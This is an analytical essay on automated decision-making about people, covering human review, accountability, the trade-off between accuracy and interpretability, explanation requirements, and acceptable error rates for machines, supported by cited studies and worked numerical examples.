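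A program that clears some applicants and sends the rest to human officers can cause unfair refusals, even though it never refuses anyone itself. If two groups are equally qualified, officers might wrongly refuse 10 percent of the qualified people whose files they read in each group. When the program clears 60 percent of one group, officers read the remaining 40 percent and wrongly refuse 4 percent of that group's qualified applicants. When it clears only 30 percent of the other group, they wrongly refuse 7 percent. This difference arises even though the officers treat everyone alike, and every refusal letter may contain sensible reasons. A program that learned from past decisions could easily produce such a difference if earlier officers favoured one group.

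The refused applicant is unlikely to discover this from her letter, which explains the officer's decision but not why the program sent her application to an officer. A court may not examine the software's role either. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant complained that an officer had used Chinook, a program for processing applications in bulk. The Federal Court held that an officer had made the decision, and reviewed whether that decision was reasonable. Chinook is a different tool from the sorting software, but the court's answer would be relevant to both.

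The arrangement also works only if wrong approvals do little harm and the number of approvals is unlimited. A visitor visa granted by mistake usually does little harm, but a mistaken prescription may do a lot. If an employer has one job to fill, software that gives it to one candidate also rejects everyone else.

Still, dividing the work is a more promising use of people than having them sign off on every decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than even the stronger of the two alone when they handled different parts of a task. That finding is also exploratory and comes from experiments, so it doesn't establish that Canada's visa decisions improved.

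### Other ways to keep someone answerable

An employee's signature shows who approved a decision, but it does not create what Bovens calls a forum, a person or body with the power to judge and impose sanctions. Liability, insurance and audit each provide part of what a forum would.

| Arrangement | Who answers, and to whom | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | An employee, to a manager | Takes in facts that the model never received | Errors that a hurried reviewer can't see |
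| Deployer liability | The organisation, to a court or regulator | Puts the cost on the party that chose the system | Harms that nobody claims for |
| Insurance | The insurer pays, and can question the deployer | Ensures there is money for victims | The same unclaimed harms |
| Audit | The organisation, to an auditor | Finds patterns across many decisions | The individual case |

Liability insurance could encourage companies to improve their systems if insurers charged less to cover well-tested ones. But insurers base prices on the claims they expect, and people who are wrongly refused seldom sue. If they sued at the rate that UnitedHealth's patients reportedly appealed, 1,000 wrong refusals would lead to about two claims. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let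 them exclude AI from some policies.

An auditor can find patterns that individual complaints don't reveal, such as the unequal clearance rates in the visa example. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. When Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers, only 18 had published an audit. The others may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can therefore cite a human reviewer as a reason not to have an audit.

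Green would require a government agency to justify in writing any plan to use an algorithm for important decisions, and to produce evidence that its proposed reviewers improve the results. The public would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. This process would be slow, and Green designed it for governments, but a bank or hospital could test its reviewers the same way without a public vote.

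Human review is more likely to make a decision accountable if it happens after the decision and the applicant can bring new facts. California lets many businesses offer an appeal to someone with authority to overturn the result, instead of letting people opt out of automation (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If Carla, the refused borrower, appeals with her new job contract, the employee who reads it has evidence that the model lacked, whereas the manager with 400 files has only the score and 18 seconds for each.

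## What do the requirements cost in accuracy and adoption?

A deployer that can't explain a complex model can have employees review the model's decisions, switch to a model that people can read, or drop the project and let people keep making the decisions. If the readable model makes more mistakes, some applicants will get wrong decisions that the complex model would have avoided. Researchers have often measured this loss of accuracy, with conflicting results, but they know much less about the dropped projects.

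### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that on well-prepared tables where every column means something, such as age or missed payments, complex models often do no better than much simpler ones. In one of her examples, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors.

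She also argues that readable models help people improve their data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance on a fixed dataset. Because her team could see how the models worked, they found mistakes in the records and false assumptions about them. Fixing these helped far more than changing the algorithm, and the most accurate models turned out to be simple.

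If she is right, vendors may keep their models opaque for commercial reasons. A company that charges for each prediction would lose most of its income if customers could apply a three-line rule themselves.

Large benchmarks are less favourable to the simplest models. They often rank methods by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win on about 91 percent of datasets (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). In *TabArena* (2025), the best linear models scored 919 and LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, scored 1,532, so LightGBM should win on about 97 percent of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison on 98 classification datasets. A tuned linear model scored 949 and CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, scored 1,169, so CatBoost should win on about 78 percent of datasets.

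Elo ratings count a narrow win the same as a wide one. *TabArena* also reports how much a method's error would fall, on average, if it matched the best method on every dataset. Error would fall by 31 percent for the best linear models and 8 percent for LightGBM, so the linear models were often well behind.

This is strong evidence against using a linear formula everywhere, but weaker evidence against Rudin's argument. A benchmark fixes the data in advance, so nobody can improve the data after reading the model. There are also better readable models than linear formulas. Additive models, such as the one Amsterdam used for welfare applications, fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they stay competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when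 the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs.

Additive models may also be harder to read than they look. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, points out that different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. For example, if income and rent rise together among a lender's customers, the model can attribute risk to either one. An applicant who reads the curves would not know that the choice was arbitrary.

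Choosing a readable model takes work too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For classification tasks, such as approving or refusing a loan, no method was reliably best, and the features of a dataset didn't help predict which method would do best. A lender that finds one readable model inaccurate therefore can't conclude that the others are too. The study didn't include complex models, so it didn't measure how much less accurate the best readable model is than a complex one. In the FinRegLab credit tests, though, one readable model closed nearly half the accuracy gap between a logistic regression and boosted trees.

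### Where complex models pull ahead

The gap has probably grown since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A lender gives the network its records of past borrowers and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. Two foundation models did best on average, and one of them, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 sets. The gains were largest when the lender had few records or few defaults to learn from.

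*TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy, but the gain isn't universal. In Cheng and colleagues' results, TabICLv2, the other leading model from the credit study, was only seven Elo points ahead of CatBoost.

Foundation models are even harder to explain than boosted trees. A boosted model is a fixed list of questions and numbers, but a foundation model's score also depends on the other borrowers in the table, so deleting some of their records could change an applicant's result. Baesens and colleagues see a possible advantage for supervisors, because a bank could use one kind of model for several tasks and simplify its validation. But if banks all relied on the same model, its errors would affect all of them.

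The case for complex models is much stronger for images and text, which don't come in columns with a clear meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images, although she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. No readable model can summarise a medical history or answer a customer's letter, so a strict rule in favour of readable models would prohibit these uses. A deployer could limit the problem by having a language model extract facts from a letter, such as the date of a missed payment, and a readable formula make the decision. An employee could then check the facts against the letter.

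### The measure can decide the answer

How much two models differ in accuracy can depend on the measure used. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared models on two public-policy tasks, predicting which Portuguese students would fail and which homes near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that schools could tutor only 25 percent of students and tax assessors could inspect only 25 percent of homes. Under those limits, the share of correct predictions among the top-ranked 25 percent matters more than overall accuracy.

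| Task and measure | Best complex model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, all predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Students, top-ranked 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Homes, all predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Homes, top-ranked 25% | 85% | 78% |

Using the readable model barely reduced performance on the student data, but on the home data it led to 7 fewer correct choices in every 100, even though overall accuracy was nearly the same. Most homes are easy to classify, so overall accuracy barely reflects differences among the few that assessors would visit.

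The researchers also tested whether people understood the readable models better. For each task, they recruited 168 people who worked in education or real estate, and asked them to predict a model's output and name its most important input. People did no better with readable models, and found them more confusing. Many of those shown a decision tree picked the input at the top as the most important. But some participants misunderstood the question about the most important input, and the test measured whether people could anticipate a model, not whether a refused applicant could check the decision.

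### Simple models or targeted explanations?

A regulator can force a lender to use a simple model, or allow a complex one and demand an explanation of it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out mathematically which is better. It assumes that the lender wants accurate predictions, that the regulator wants something slightly different, and that the regulator can understand only a short summary of a complex model.

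Suppose a lender estimates risk from two facts, whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether she has a credit line secured on her home. The regulator worries that people who have borrowed against their homes may be riskier in a recession, and wants the lender to add 6 points to their estimated risk. Each kind of applicant is equally common, and the regulator can follow only one fact at a time.

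| Applicant | Lender's choice | Regulator's choice | Simple model, past default only | Complex model, explained by past default | Complex model, explained by home credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Past default only | 15% | 15% | 23% | 18% | 15% |
| Home credit only | 3% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Both | 25% | 31% | 23% | 28% | 31% |

If the regulator allows only a simple model based on past defaults, it controls every score, but the scores are crude. If it allows the complex model, it can require the average scores of people with and without a given characteristic, such as a past default, to match its own figures. A general-purpose explanation would use past default, because that explains most of the variation in the lender's scores. The lender could then comply by adding 3 points to everyone's score, which would leave every score wrong by 3 points. If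 the explanation used home credit instead, the lender would have to add 6 points only to the people whose scores needed correcting.

The complex model with an explanation is better for the regulator if

average of (L − R − d)² < average of (R − s)²

L is the lender's preferred score and R is the regulator's. The simple formula closest to the difference between them is d, and the simple formula closest to R is s. In the example, the right side is 34, and the left side is 9 with the general explanation and 0 with the targeted one. The complex model is therefore the better choice when the difference between the two scores is easier to summarise than the regulator's scoring rule.

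The simple model works better than the complex model with an explanation when the regulator's own rule is simple but the disagreement is complicated. If the regulator wanted a score of 15 percent for everyone with a past default and 5 percent for everyone else, the simple model would produce exactly those scores. With the complex model, some scores would still be wrong by 5 percentage points even under the best one-fact explanation.

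Blattner and colleagues then tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files. The regulator in their test wanted to narrow the gap in scores between ethnic minorities and other applicants, and could see a summary based on five variables.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.6 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
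| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 points | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation removed the gap and raised the error by about 10 percent, while the simple model raised the error by 18 percent and still kept part of the gap. This fits a theoretical result in Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. But a lender won't necessarily choose that classifier, and the complex model had the largest gap of all when it was unconstrained.

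The comparison is somewhat unfair to readable models, because a linear formula with five variables is about the weakest model a lender would consider. An additive model with 20 inputs might have done much better. The regulator also has to know which misconduct to look for, since an explanation designed to detect ethnic differences may miss reckless lending. The explanation goes to the regulator and covers all applicants at once, so a refused applicant learns nothing about her own case.

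### Could mandatory explanations harm consumers?

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, argue that full explanations can hurt customers by making competing firms too similar. In their model, two firms sell a product such as a loan, and a customer's benefit is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)m

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's annoyance at a poor explanation. It depends on how much customers care about explanations (t), how far the firm's explanation style is from the one this customer prefers (m), and how much the firm explains (ξ, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything).

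A firm whose explanations suit a customer better can charge her a little more. When a regulator sets ξ to 1, the last term disappears for everyone and the firms lose this advantage. If their products are also equally good, they can compete only on price. In some cases both then lose money and leave the market, so customers can't buy from either.

The same model gives fairly strong support to milder rules, because requiring some explanation generally left society at least as well off as making it optional. The harm came from requiring too much. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations cost nothing to produce and don't reduce accuracy, so neither of these usual complaints explains the harm.

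The model fits people shopping for a loan better than people refused one, because every customer in it buys from one of the firms. These customers value an explanation only as a feature of the product, and nobody uses it to correct a wrong record or expose discrimination. The argument is a reason to doubt that more explanation is always better, but it has little bearing on the people the requirements mainly protect.

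### How managers react to regulation

Managers may avoid AI just because they have been thinking about the law. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed more than a thousand American managers in health care, transport and retail. A control group read nothing about regulation. Each of the others read one of four messages:

- a proposed federal law that would make large firms assess their own AI systems
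- the approach of the agency that regulates the manager's industry
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights
- California's new privacy law

The managers then said how many business processes, from 0 to 10 or more, they would use AI for in the coming year. The message about the proposed federal law lowered the number by about 16 percent, or roughly half a process per firm given an average of about 3.4. The effect was stronger in firms with revenue below $10 million, and appeared in health care and retail but not in transport. Managers also planned to spend more of their AI budget on strategy and less on training employees.

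The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), reports the same trade-off between concern about ethics and willingness to adopt AI. The researchers' Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, states that all four messages lowered the intention to adopt it.

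The message about existing law described rules that already applied to every manager in the survey, including the control group, so a new burden can't explain the drop. The message may have alerted managers to a risk they had overlooked, or they may just have been reacting to reading about lawsuits a minute before answering. The experiment measured intentions, and nobody checked what the firms later did. It also didn't isolate the effect of a duty to explain decisions, because the messages covered safety, privacy and liability as well.

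### What businesses say holds them back

In surveys about why businesses don't use AI, law usually ranks below more ordinary obstacles. Kislaya Prasad of the University of Maryland surveyed 885 American executives and middle managers, according to Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey*. Companies without AI most often said they had no clear use for it, and next most often that they lacked expertise or resources, according to Bulldog Reporter.

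Official surveys from the past few years support this. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in 2023 that firms' most common difficulty in adopting AI was identifying a use for it (39 percent), followed by cost (21 percent) and skills (16 percent). In a 2020 survey for the European Commission, 57 percent of firms cited trouble hiring skilled staff as an obstacle and 52 percent cited cost, compared with 33 percent for liability for damage. The US Census Bureau has found that firms with no plans to use AI mostly consider it irrelevant to their business.

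Explanation requirements may still matter where they apply, despite these rankings. Most of the firms were not considering AI for decisions about people, and a bakery that sees no use for AI has no reason to consider the requirements. Financial firms, many of which already use AI, do raise explainability with their regulators. The surveys' categories are also broad, so a firm worried about explaining refusals might have chosen liability, skills or cost.

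### Measuring the delay

The obstacles managers report don't show how much a requirement delayed adoption. A manager who blames the law might have dropped the project anyway, and one who blames cost may be including the legal fees of complying. To estimate a requirement's effect, researchers would need similar deployers with and without it, and records of when each began using machine learning for the decisions it covers. They could then compare how adoption changed in the two groups after the rule took effect.

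In a 2009 study, Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker compared American states with different medical privacy laws and estimated that privacy rules reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24 percent. No study appears to have made a similar estimate for explanation requirements. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,000 American and British managers, tested the effects of information about productivity and job losses, not regulation.

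Researchers could use recent legal changes to estimate how the requirements affect adoption. Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026 and the EU did not, so they could compare lenders in both places. Suppose the share using machine learning to approve loans rose from 20 to 32 percent in Britain and from 20 to 27 percent in similar EU countries. The estimated effect of the looser rules would be (32 − 20) − (27 − 20) = 5 percentage points. But Britain mainly relaxed the conditions for automating a decision and kept the duty to inform people about it, so researchers would learn little from this estimate about the effect of requiring explanations. Colorado's law of January 2027 will be a closer test of that effect, although it also adds rights to correct data and request human review.

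The requirements could also increase adoption. Brookings suggests that clear rules could encourage firms that are waiting to learn what the law allows because redesigning a system later is expensive. The FDA provided similar clarity when it created a device category for autonomous tests of diabetic eye disease. Online platforms make billions of automated decisions despite their duty to give reasons.

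The manager experiment gives only weak support to the idea that clear requirements slow adoption less than vague ones. Messages about a specific agency reduced adoption plans less than the message about a general law, perhaps because managers could tell what the agency wanted. But the transport agency's message described efforts to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, so managers may have responded to its content rather than its clarity. A better test would give two groups of managers the same duty to explain refusals, but provide one group with a model letter and the other with only the words "meaningful information".

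## Must a machine that cannot explain itself be more reliable?

Suppose a benefits office wants to replace its officials with a machine that gives no reasons. The officials get 10 percent of cases wrong, but they explain their decisions, and appeals correct 40 percent of the errors. People find the machine's decisions harder to challenge, so appeals correct only 10 percent of its errors. These rates are hypothetical.

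In 1,000 cases the officials make 100 errors, of which 60 stand. If the machine makes 67 errors, appeals correct about 7 and the other 60 stand. The machine therefore leaves no more uncorrected errors than the officials only if it errs in at most 6.7 percent of cases. This limit is its required reliability, and the general formula for it is

m = h(1 − a) / [w(1 − b)]

Here h is the officials' error rate, a is the share of their errors that appeals correct, and b is the same share for the machine. The weight w is how bad an uncorrected machine error is compared with an uncorrected human one, so w = 2 means the machine error counts double.

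| Machine errors that appeals correct (b) | Weight of a machine error (w) | Highest acceptable error rate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 2 | 3.3% |
| 40% | 1 | 10% |
| 40% | 2 | 5% |

In the third row, the machine's errors are as easy to correct as the officials' and are given equal weight, so the machine only has to be as reliable as the officials.

Savings raise the limit. If s is the saving per decision divided by the cost of an uncorrected human error, the top of the fraction becomes h(1 − a) + s. With an error cost of £1,000 and a saving of £12 per decision, s is 0.012 and the limit in the first row rises from 6.7 to 8 percent. At the new limit, the office saves £12,000 in 1,000 cases and 12 more applicants lose £1,000 each, so the office gains as much as the applicants lose.

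The formula has no term for explanation, which affects the result only by helping people get errors corrected. An office can raise b in other ways, such as letting people correct their records, submit new evidence or run altered records through the model. Someone who values reasons for their own sake, as a sign of respect or a commitment to treat the next person the same way, will think the formula leaves something out. They could add a penalty for every unexplained decision, which would tighten the limit again.

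### Are a machine's errors worse than a person's?

People who see a model make mistakes lose confidence in it faster than they do in a person who makes mistakes, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus.

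Choosing the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen that its predictions were better than their own. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group but 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own larger errors did not clearly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The pattern also held when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions, and in a different task where people's errors were almost twice the size of the model's.

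These participants misjudged which forecaster would do better, and it cost them money. That is different from believing that a machine's error does more harm than an identical human one. A regulator that raised w because of results like these would build a known mistake into its standard.

A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to accept a system, but it also suggests that an appeal process that changes very little could win acceptance while correcting few errors.

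Later work found less uniform results. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues of 163 studies. People preferred AI only when they thought that it was more capable than humans and that the decision did not need to be personal, as in fraud detection. They resisted it in job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they wanted someone to recognise their particular circumstances. Many decisions that people are owed reasons for are personal in this way.

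*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which samples from the US military academy at West Point and the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The rejection rate was about 45 percent in both samples. The researchers counted every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, although some participants may have rejected it because they misread the task. In other experiments, reviewers relied too much on AI advice.

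Asking people how many errors they would accept comes closer to measuring w. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey that did this with a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany, covering credit scoring, hiring, reoffending and healthy living. For all but credit scoring, half the sample answered about algorithms and half about human experts. On average, people expected algorithms to make 20 to 30 errors per 100 cases but would accept only 5 to 7. They had no consistent preference between algorithms and experts. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from experts, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms. These answers suggest that w is close to 1, and that people want both algorithms and experts to make far fewer errors than they expect them to make.

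An acceptable error rate can also be more lenient than it sounds. About 21 in 1,000 German consumers default in a year. At the rates people accepted, a credit score would catch 20 of them but also flag 58 of the 979 who would pay. Those 58 are only 6 percent of reliable payers but about three-quarters of the people flagged. Anyone who sets a limit on errors therefore has to specify which group the percentage refers to.

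Hospital staff in Copenhagen held a machine to a stricter standard than people. Their radiology department had just introduced a program that diagnoses osteoarthritis of the knee, and it misclassified the first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues then asked staff at a morning meeting how often people and AI may be wrong on this task (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023). The 44 staff in the analysis accepted an error rate of 11.3 percent from people and 6.8 percent from AI. The program had been wrong in 13 percent of cases in an earlier test, and human readers in 10 to 14 percent, so the 6.8 percent limit would exclude a program that performs about as well as people.

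The Copenhagen staff may have set a lower limit for AI mainly because they expected its errors to be harder to correct, rather than because they considered them worse. If they expected 10 percent of the AI's errors and 40 percent of people's to be corrected, as in the illustration, a limit of 11.3 percent for people would become 7.5 percent for AI even with w = 1. Since they answered 6.8 percent, w would then be only about 1.1. If they thought both kinds of error equally correctable, w would be about 1.7. The survey was small and informal and didn't cover correction, so it can't settle which is right.

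### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Nobody can appeal against a fatal crash, whether a person or a machine was driving, so a and b are both zero in the formula. Only w can then account for any extra safety that people demand from a self-driving car.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*. Half judged a series of fatality risks for human-driven cars and half judged them for self-driving cars, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept" (Insurance Journal, 2018). People would accept self-driving cars only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones (Claims Journal, 2018), which puts w at about four to five. The survey used a convenience sample from one city, and the researchers called the results "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate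 All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 4,566 Americans across three studies. In the first, only 11 percent said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. In the third, people on average wanted even a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers, but they wanted a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79 percent.

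Part of the reason is that people overrate their own driving. The typical respondent in the first study thought that two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded more from self-driving cars. When the researchers told some participants about this bias, those participants lowered their opinion of their own driving and asked less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't clearly change. This explanation fits lending or welfare poorly, because a refused applicant doesn't imagine that she would otherwise have decided her own case.

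Shariff and colleagues also discuss betrayal aversion, an especially strong reaction to harm from something meant to protect. In an earlier experiment they cite, people chose a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of failing over one with a 1 percent chance of failing and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. If the two harms are equally serious, these people treated harm from the vaccine as more than 100 times as bad as harm from the disease.

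A weight that large is hard to defend as policy. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated that releasing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Attitudes still matter in practice, because safer cars save lives only if people ride in them. But the surveys asked about hypothetical cars, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave quite differently when they can buy or hail a real one.

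### Would people give up explanation for accuracy?

People say explanation matters, but many would trade some of it for accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants generally rated explainability as more than "moderately important", even when an AI system was accurate. They cared most about explanations when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines.

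In two of the studies, participants had to choose a point on a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable system that was "not at all accurate". On average, they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which people had most wanted explanations.

The lean toward accuracy was small, however, at about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people wanted a good deal of both. The ends of the slider are also unrealistic, since a system with no accuracy is useless however well anyone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

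*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, that had much longer to think about the choice. Each jury had 18 members, who heard from experts and debated for five days. The jurors voted on which of three systems should be used in each of four situations. One system gave a full explanation but was less accurate than human experts, another gave a partial explanation and matched the experts, and the third gave no explanation but beat them.

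| Situation | Full explanation, worse than experts | Partial explanation, equal to experts | No explanation, better than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought about lives saved and kidneys wasted. In recruitment, they put little weight on accuracy because they doubted there was one "best person for the job" and wanted rejected candidates to learn how to improve. They also worried more about biased data in the non-medical cases.

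The jurors may have voted as they did in the kidney case partly because they were thinking of patients who get a match. They reasoned that a matched patient mainly needs to know that a kidney is available. A patient whom the system keeps passing over might want to know why. The choice of witnesses could also have affected the votes. In the medical cases the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke charity worker, but in the others they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff.

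Even the medical votes don't show that people would accept an unexplained system that is only as accurate as a human expert. The unexplained system was always more accurate than the experts, so a juror who believed that such a system must be more reliable than a person could have voted for it every time. To find out how much more reliable people require it to be, researchers would have to offer an unexplained system at several levels of accuracy, including the experts' own.

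### The case for judging by results

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known argument for putting accuracy first in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that they were right to do this because they had good evidence that the treatments helped.

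Plausible explanations in medicine have also turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it, but stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were more likely to develop cancer and die. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than theory when causes are poorly understood, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice".

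London proposes that hospitals use a model only for the specific task on which researchers have tested it, compare it with ordinary care in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. A good score alone would not be enough. The FDA reasoned somewhat similarly when it authorised an autonomous eye test based on a trial. Since April 2026, SR 26-2 has let American banks use benchmarking where a theory of the model is impractical.

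This argument works well against the demand for a causal explanation. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't say how it works, but can justify the prescription by pointing to trials in which similar patients improved. The analogy with treatment is weaker for lending and welfare decisions, because a patient can refuse lithium or try something else, but a rejected applicant can't decline the decision.

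London and his critics disagree about a well-known example. A neural network learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true, but only because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could safely go home, it might have sent away some of the patients most at risk. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and adjust.

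London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that using it for a different decision would be a mistake. That is right, but someone has to notice that the decisions differ. Testing the network on past records would have confirmed its prediction about asthma. The researchers found the problem because a readable model trained on the same data contained the pattern as an explicit rule, which a doctor could see made no sense as advice.

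*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act alone, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. This distinction depends on doctors catching errors in advice whose reasoning they can't follow, which they often fail to do. An autonomous system that has passed a strict trial might well be safer than an untested one whose advice a busy doctor approves.

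### When a good record isn't enough

London's argument depends on past results remaining a reliable guide to future ones. Aspirin doesn't change and human bodies change slowly, but borrowers can change within months in a recession. If nobody understands how a model works, there is little warning that its record no longer applies.

The deployer then has to test the machine again, which takes more data than people might expect. Suppose it makes 50 errors in 1,000 test cases. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.8 to 6.5 percent, just inside the 6.7 percent limit in the illustration. With 25 errors in 500 cases, the observed rate is the same but the interval extends to 7.3 percent, so the test doesn't establish that the machine meets the limit. Rare errors take far more data to measure. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive billions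 of miles before anyone could be sure how their safety compares with that of human drivers.

An error rate also doesn't show whether the mistakes fall on the same people. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If they all use the same model and cut-off, the chance is one in ten, which is 100 times as high, even though each lender's error rate is the same.

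Some patients have the same worry. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women were much readier to forgive a radiologist than an AI system for missing a cancer. Most expected technology not to fail, which is a poor reason for a stricter standard. But two pointed out that one radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, while an AI system could repeat its mistake everywhere. This is a sound reason to set w above 1, and it doesn't depend on a general dislike of machines. However, a developer who finds a fault in a shared model can fix it for everyone at once, which no manager can do for a hundred radiologists with different weaknesses.

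Some errors never appear in the record. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and lends to the other 700, of whom 35 default. It can count those 35 mistakes, but it never learns how many of the 300 would have repaid. It could estimate that number by lending to 30 of them at random. If 24 repay and six default, it can estimate that about 240 of the 300 would have repaid. Rebitschek and colleagues note a similar gap in the data on reoffending, which include only the people who are caught.

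In hindsight those 240 refusals were errors, but a lender with a 10 percent limit on risk was right to refuse a group in which 20 percent default, unless it had information that could have identified the safer applicants. Any count of errors depends on what standard is used, and in lending people can at least agree on what happened to the loans.

### Decisions that no outcome can check

Many decisions about people are not predictions. When Ana asked the town's fund for help with a boiler, the official had to decide whether she could "reasonably afford" the repair. Nothing that happens to Ana later will show whether the official decided correctly. Even if she borrows the money and gets by, the official may have been wrong to refuse her, because the question was what the rule entitled her to.

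Researchers can score a machine on such cases only by comparing it with people who apply the rule. Suppose three senior officials separately decide 200 old applications to the fund. They agree on 160, and the machine gives the same answer in 156 of those, so its error rate on the clear cases is 2.5 percent. The other 40 applications have no agreed answer to compare it with. Using the majority view for those would measure only how often the machine gives the same answer as two officials rather than the third.

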